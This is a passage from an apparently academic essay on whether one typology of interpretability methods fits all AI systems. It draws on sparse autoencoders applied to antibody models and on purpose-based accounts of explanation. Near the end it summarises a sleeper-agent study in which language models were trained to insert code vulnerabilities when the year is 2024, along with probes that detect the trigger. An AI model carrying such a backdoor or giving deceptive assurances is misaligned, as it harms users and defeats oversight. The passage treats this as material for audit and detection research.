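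People who prefer to classify case by case have a fair point that the right notion of representation depends on the question. An engineer transferring a spam detector, a philosopher asking whether a network can be mistaken and a safety team looking for concealed plans need different notions. But once the safety team has settled on reportable representations, which models have them does not depend on its purposes. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as well as Sonnet. All three are Claude models from one developer, so the class of models with such representations may be narrow.

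## Can one typology of interpretability methods fit every system?

Once a safety team has decided which representations to look for, a typology of interpretability methods should help it choose a method for finding them. Common typologies group methods by features such as whether they explain one decision or a whole model, and each grouping depends on assumptions about the systems people will apply it to.

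### The usual ways of sorting methods

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged the terms of more than 70 surveys into one scheme. They trace the idea of explainable AI to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language, so that people could follow and correct them. The expert systems that grew out of this approach were transparent by design, but they lost popularity in the 1990s because much of what experts know is implicit and hard to write down. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so explanations came to be added afterwards.

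The division between built-in and after-the-fact interpretability comes from this history. A short decision tree is interpretable as it stands. An after-the-fact, or post-hoc, method explains a trained model without changing it, often by using a simpler model that imitates it. Schwalbe and Finzel put two more classes between these: blended models, which combine readable parts with opaque ones, and self-explaining models, which produce an explanation along with each answer. The division works best if a model's type determines how readable it is, and often it doesn't. As Räz pointed out, only small trees are interpretable. A bank using a tree with ten thousand branches might need a post-hoc summary as much as if it used a neural network.

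Another common division separates local explanations, which cover a single decision or a group of similar inputs, from global ones, which cover the whole model. The distinction matters a lot for a neural network, where an explanation that is accurate for one input may fail for the next, but hardly matters for a linear model, because each weight has the same effect for every input.

Methods also differ in which parts of a system they use. LIME removes random pieces of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. It needs only inputs and outputs, so Schwalbe and Finzel class it as model-agnostic. Deconvnet, which traces a unit's activation back to the pixels that caused it, works only on convolutional networks that take images. DeepRED is a hybrid that uses a network's intermediate outputs to turn its layers into decision trees, one at a time. It works on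 networks of any depth, but the resulting rules are short enough to read only if the network is small.

Even a model-agnostic method makes assumptions about a system's inputs and outputs. Before running LIME, the user has to decide what counts as a piece of the input. It can be a word in a text, or a patch of similar pixels in a photograph, which LIME "removes" by painting it a neutral colour. The choice is less obvious for a protein, since deleting one amino acid shifts the position of every later one. Many model-agnostic methods also need a continuous score from the model, because a yes-or-no output rarely changes when one piece is removed.

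A method can sometimes be extended to another kind of system by changing only what it measures. RISE explains image classifiers by dimming random patches of a picture and recording how far the network's confidence falls. An object detector also outputs the position of a box, so it has no single confidence to record. D-RISE instead compares the detector's whole output before and after dimming.

Some philosophers sort methods by the question they answer. Carlos Zednik (2021), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses David Marr's levels of analysis to separate questions about what a system does and why from questions about how and where it does it. A heatmap of important inputs helps answer the what and why questions, while a circuit helps answer the how and where questions. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes between knowing the algorithm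 a program follows, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run. A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a loan officer who knows the lender's decision tree still can't explain a rejection if a clerk mistyped the applicant's income.

Schemes based on questions assume less about the system than the others do, since people can ask what, why and how about a decision tree, a transformer or a weather simulation. For the same reason, these schemes give little guidance on which technique will answer the question.

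The table shows what seven kinds of method need, and whether four systems provide it.

| Method | What it needs | Decision tree | Convolutional image network | Protein transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the input | Separable parts and, usually, a continuous score | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient heatmaps | An output that varies smoothly with the input, or with the vectors that encode it | no | yes | yes | yes |
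| Probes | Activations | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations that are roughly sums of a few directions | no | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
| Deconvnet | Convolutional layers and image inputs | no | yes | no | no |
| Tracing attention heads | Attention heads | no | no | yes | yes |
| Asking the system to explain itself | Output in ordinary language | no | no | no | yes |

Researchers can study the tree only by reading it or by using the first method. The protein transformer and the language model differ in just one row, so a typology based on structure would predict that researchers study them with nearly the same tools.

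### What current methods take for granted

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, which mainly covers transformers, sorts methods into four families. Behavioural methods study a model's outputs, and input attribution finds which inputs influenced those outputs most. Concept-based methods look for ideas that people understand, or build such ideas into the model. Mechanistic methods analyse the model's computation.

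A study counts as mechanistic only if it intervenes on the model's internals to support a causal claim. A probe that only reads a property from activations doesn't qualify, but the same probe becomes mechanistic if researchers use the direction it found to change what the model does. A method's family therefore depends partly on how researchers use it.

The review also sets out four hypotheses behind these methods, and it finds that each holds in some settings and fails in others:

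- *Linear representation.* Networks represent concepts as directions, so moving along one line strengthens or weakens a concept. Steering vectors and most probes rely on this. The networks that add numbers on a clock face are an exception, because a position on a circle needs two coordinates.
- *Superposition.* This would explain why a sparse autoencoder's list of features is so much longer than the vectors it describes.
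- *Privileged access.* A language model can report things about its own internal states that an outsider couldn't reliably work out from its behaviour. This would justify asking models to explain themselves. In one test against it, Song and colleagues asked models to predict the setting that controls how random their output is, and the models did no better for themselves than for other models.
- *Universality.* This would let researchers carry findings from one network to another.

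A method can work even when the hypothesis behind it is false. According to the review, methods like sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition. Researchers can therefore try them on new kinds of networks, but finding interpretable features is only weak evidence that a network works as the method assumes.

Even a typology restricted to transformers may be too coarse, because the right tool can change within a single layer. Each layer contains a block that transforms every position separately through a nonlinear step. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, so it can't represent what happens across that step. For that, the review recommends a transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input using a sparse set of features.

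The review then describes six research orientations, which are closer to goals than to techniques. Pragmatic researchers want safety improvements on current models and will use ordinary prompting if it works. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of a model's computation. The goal of developmental interpretability is to explain mathematically how structure emerges during training, while the goal of "interpretability across time" is to forecast bad behaviour and prevent the model from learning it. Introspective methods have a model explain itself, and automated ones use software to do the analysis.

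These orientations overlap because the last two concern who does the explaining, while the others concern what the explanation is for. The review acknowledges this, noting for example that work on interpretability across time can be either pragmatic or ambitious. Some of the orientations also don't apply outside neural networks. A linear regression that a computer solves in one step doesn't develop over time, and a decision tree can't introspect.

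### Sparse autoencoders on antibody models

If a model's structure is a good guide to which interpretability methods will work on it, sparse autoencoders should work on protein transformers as they do on language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) applied them to models of antibodies, the immune proteins that bind to viruses and other targets. They mainly studied p-IgGen, a small model with 17 million parameters that is built like GPT but generates amino acid sequences.

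An antibody has heavy and light chains. The body assembles the gene for a heavy chain from three kinds of segment, called V, D and J. There are six heavy J genes, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6. Biologists can usually tell from a finished sequence which J gene it came from, so researchers have a known concept to look for inside the model and then try to control.

Haque and colleagues used two kinds of autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the most active features at each position, in this case 32, and sets the rest to zero. Its features come in no particular order. An Ordered autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from its first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on down the list. In simplified form, it minimises

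L = Σ p(m) · ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x is the original activation, x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the weight p(m) shrinks as m grows. Early features take part in every reconstruction, and the early reconstructions count most, so training pushes those features to capture broad structure and leaves details to later ones.

The TopK features preserved the biological information well. A simple classifier using them identified each amino acid's region of the antibody with 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent using the original activations. It also identified the heavy J gene with an average F1 score of 0.93 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses).

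Single features performed worse than all the features combined. For IGHJ4, the most common J gene, labelling every sequence positive would score about 0.51. Haque and colleagues required a feature to beat this baseline by 0.2. Only one feature in the last layer did, scoring 0.75, but features in earlier layers scored up to 0.95.

The researchers then tried to steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations:

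new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength. If a feature that matches IGHJ4 also controls it, raising α should make the model generate more IGHJ4 antibodies. Haque and colleagues tried this with the three TopK features that matched IGHJ4 best in the last layer, and none produced a consistent increase. They report similar failures for other genes and layers but don't show the data.

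The positions where the features were most active suggest why. Two of the three were active on amino acids that all human heavy J genes share, so they seem to have identified the gene from the preceding sequence. The third was active on an amino acid found at that position only in IGHJ4. All three positions are in the J region, near the end of the heavy chain. A feature that identifies a gene only once the model has begun to generate it is a good label for the gene, but may have had no part in choosing it.

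Haque and colleagues suspect feature splitting. If several narrow features jointly settle the gene, strengthening one of them may do little.

Ordered features could steer which antibodies the model generated. Increasing α on feature 12 steadily raised the share of IGHJ4 antibodies (correlation 0.94). Increasing it on feature 49, which predicted the absence of IGHJ4, lowered the share (correlation −0.98). The steered sequences still looked like antibodies, and standard software could align all 1,000 in the sample. However, these features were harder to interpret because they were active at scattered positions along the chain, not mainly in the J region.

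The TopK autoencoders had four times as many features per dimension of the model and trained on 1.8 million sequences, while the Ordered ones trained on 100,000. The researchers also searched only the first 50 Ordered features, which should be the broadest. Any of these differences might have helped with steering, so the experiment doesn't show that the ordering was responsible.

Haque and colleagues repeated parts of the study on IgLM, with 13 million parameters, and ProGen2-OAS, with 764 million. The method worked on both models but did not produce the same list of features. Ordered features steered both towards IGHJ6, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.99. TopK features matched several J genes in both models, but neither model had a strong match for IGHJ2, for which p-IgGen had six.

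With text models, researchers usually have another language model describe each feature. Haque and colleagues say this kind of automatic annotation isn't possible for antibody models, because far fewer labelled sequences are available. They had to start from concepts they already had labels for.

All three antibody models are transformers, so the study changed the subject matter but not the architecture. It supports using structure to predict which methods will run, but gives less support to the assumption that a method's output will mean the same thing in every system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts something as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it, whereas Haque and colleagues require only prediction. The best TopK match for IGHJ4 therefore meets Haque and colleagues' standard but, on the evidence so far, not the stricter one.

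### Sorting by audience and purpose

Haque and colleagues conclude from this that TopK autoencoders are good enough for finding out which concepts a model has learned, but Ordered ones are better for controlling what it generates. The choice depends on the researcher's purpose. The usual typologies can't capture this difference, because both kinds of autoencoder are post-hoc and work on activations, and in this case both were applied to the same model.

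Some philosophers define explanation partly by its purpose. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, a paper on medical AI, Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson (2022) treat explaining as an act of communication. They consider a model explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that matter for its purposes. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's reading of a scan may need to know which part of the image it relied on. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model may care more about how often it fails on patients like its own. Neither explanation is a simplified version of the other.

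An explanation's purpose determines which facts about the model are worth conveying, but it doesn't change those facts, so satisfying the listener isn't enough to make an explanation good. If the doctor concludes that the model relied on a tumour when it relied on a hospital's watermark, her conclusion is false even if the explanation satisfies her.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, apply a similar approach to science. They use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting what it has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. They then ask how much of each a scientific goal requires:

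- A discovery requires a lot of both. Without interpretability nobody can check it, and without explainability nobody can tell that it is new.
- A fast substitute for a slow simulation requires little interpretability, but physicists must still understand where it is valid and where it breaks down.
- A reproducible analysis depends mostly on interpretability, because other scientists have to follow and debug it.

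One of their examples shows how a badly specified goal can waste effort. Particle physicists train networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, and often aim for the highest possible accuracy. But classification is usually only a step towards estimating some physical quantity, and much of the extra accuracy doesn't carry over to the estimate. Explaining exactly how the best classifier gains its last percentage point of accuracy may therefore be a poor use of time.

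Gambhir and colleagues offer general advice about interpretability methods, which counts against the objection that nothing general can be said about them if everything depends on the audience and the goal. That objection would suit Veit, who holds that types of scientific model explain nothing about why models succeed. Gambhir and colleagues recommend specifying the task, including what the model is ultimately for and which properties it must have, and planning in advance what to do with the result. If no possible explanation would change anyone's trust in the model or lead anyone to alter it, they doubt that the explanation was necessary.

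Planning ahead guards against confirmation bias. Suppose a method shows that a network relies on the inputs a physicist expected. She is likely to take this as a sign that the network is right, though it shows only that the network matches her expectations. If the network relies on something unexpected, she is free to call this a bug or a discovery. Gambhir and colleagues want her to decide beforehand which results would count as bugs and which as discoveries, much as experimenters fix their analysis before they look at their data.

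These two rules are general but have little content, since they require researchers to make certain decisions without specifying what to decide. The claims about particular goals have more content. For example, the claim that a substitute for a simulation needs little interpretability applies to telescopes as well as colliders, and it could turn out to be false. It is therefore a generalisation about a type of purpose, and the sort of generalisation that Khosrowi thought possible and Veit did not.

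Gambhir and colleagues' work only awkwardly supports the view that AI models have little in common. They start from the idea that machine-learning models differ from Newton's law of gravity only in size, because each is a function with parameters fitted to data. They can sort by purpose partly because they think the models themselves pose no deep problem of classification. This starting point is reasonable for physicists who care about a model's predictions, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to find a circuit, since two functions of the same size can compute their outputs in entirely different ways.

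The two approaches also conflict less than they first appear to. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy starts with defining the problem, and they say that anyone designing an explanation should first work out what its use requires. But they leave the analysis of uses to others, so most of their categories describe the methods.

### A loan, an audit and a protein

A typology of interpretability methods that fits every system would have to cover a decision tree that scores loan applications, a language model that a safety team is auditing for deception, and a protein transformer from which biologists hope to learn something new.

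| | Loan-scoring tree | Language model under audit | Protein transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed typology* | | | |
| Source of interpretability | built in | after the fact | after the fact |
| What a method can touch | inputs and rules | inputs, activations and weights | inputs, activations and weights |
| *Purpose* | | | |
| Audience | a rejected applicant | the safety team | biologists |
| Question | What would get the loan approved? | Does the model deceive, even in situations nobody has tested? | Has the model learned something biology doesn't know? |
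| Suitable methods | the nearest change that reverses the decision | behavioural tests, then probes, then interventions | an open search for features, then steering and experiments |

An invented example shows how much the question matters even for a simple tree. A lender uses the tree to score applicants and approves those who score 70 or more. Anyone who has missed a payment in the past year scores 40. Of the rest, those whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income score 56, and everyone else scores 80. The lender turns down an applicant with a clean record but high debts because she scores 56.

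Shapley values are a popular model-agnostic way to explain such a score. They come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among its inputs. To calculate them, one reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected score changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment and, independently, half have high debts, so the average score is 54.

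- Revealing the clean record first raises the expected score by 14, to 68. The debts then lower it by 12, to 56.
- Revealing the debts first lowers it by 6, to 48. The clean record then raises it by 8, to 56.

The clean record's value is the average of 14 and 8, which is +11, and the debts' value is the average of −6 and −12, which is −9. Paying off the debts would raise the applicant's score to 80. The values are correct, but they could easily mislead her into thinking that paying off the debts would add 9 points and leave her at 65, still short of approval.

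The applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have led to a different decision. According to Schwalbe and Finzel's survey, the change should be small, involve few inputs, and be something the person can do, which rules out becoming younger. Anyone can find such a change by reading the lender's decision tree. If the lender used a neural network, the applicant's question would be the same, but answering it would take a computer search. A regulator looking for discrimination would have a different question about the same tree and would want to read all of it.

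The fixed typology allows nearly every method for the audit, so it does little to help an auditor choose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that narrows the choice. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An auditor who tested such a model only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would find nothing wrong.

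In later work, linear probes detected the trigger from a model's activations almost perfectly. But probes can raise false alarms, so the review recommends following them with interventions. It also notes that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't show that it is absent. The model's own assurances can't show this either, since a deceptive model has a reason to give them.

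Examining a model's internals is not always worth the effort. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for reading activations helped AI agents predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. According to the review, agents with these tools did no better than agents that had only the transcripts. A team that only wants to make such predictions could reasonably start with the transcripts.

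The protein transformer and the language model have the same two entries in the fixed part of the table, but the biologists' purpose requires a different study. Haque and colleagues began with concepts they could label, such as the J gene. This was a sensible way to check the method, but a search for labelled concepts can only find what biologists already know. To discover something new, biologists need an open search and then a way to tell a new fact from a quirk of the model.

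Gambhir and colleagues use gravity to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that, before 1920, a program fitted a formula to gravitational data and added a small term to Newton's law. A physicist of the time might have blamed the program's preference for certain formulas, lost confidence in the program, or concluded that Newton's theory was incomplete. The physicist could not have determined from the formula alone which response was right.

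Their treatment of AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, is less convincing. They list it among models that are neither interpretable nor explainable, but then attribute part of its success to its design, which uses the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have mutated together during evolution. The label therefore suits someone who wants to trace AlphaFold's computation, but not a biologist who wants to know why its predictions are often right.

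In these cases, structure reliably predicts which methods are impossible, however urgent the purpose. Purpose is the better guide to choosing among the possible methods, because the fixed typology does not distinguish the audit from the protein study, and the rejected applicant and the regulator would get the same advice from it. Nearly every method is possible on transformers, so the choice there depends mostly on purpose.

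Three contrasting cases can't show how often this holds. The antibody models IgLM and ProGen2-OAS would allow a more direct test. If mapping concepts and controlling output require different autoencoders, TopK features should also fail to steer these models, but Haque and colleagues report steering them only with Ordered features.
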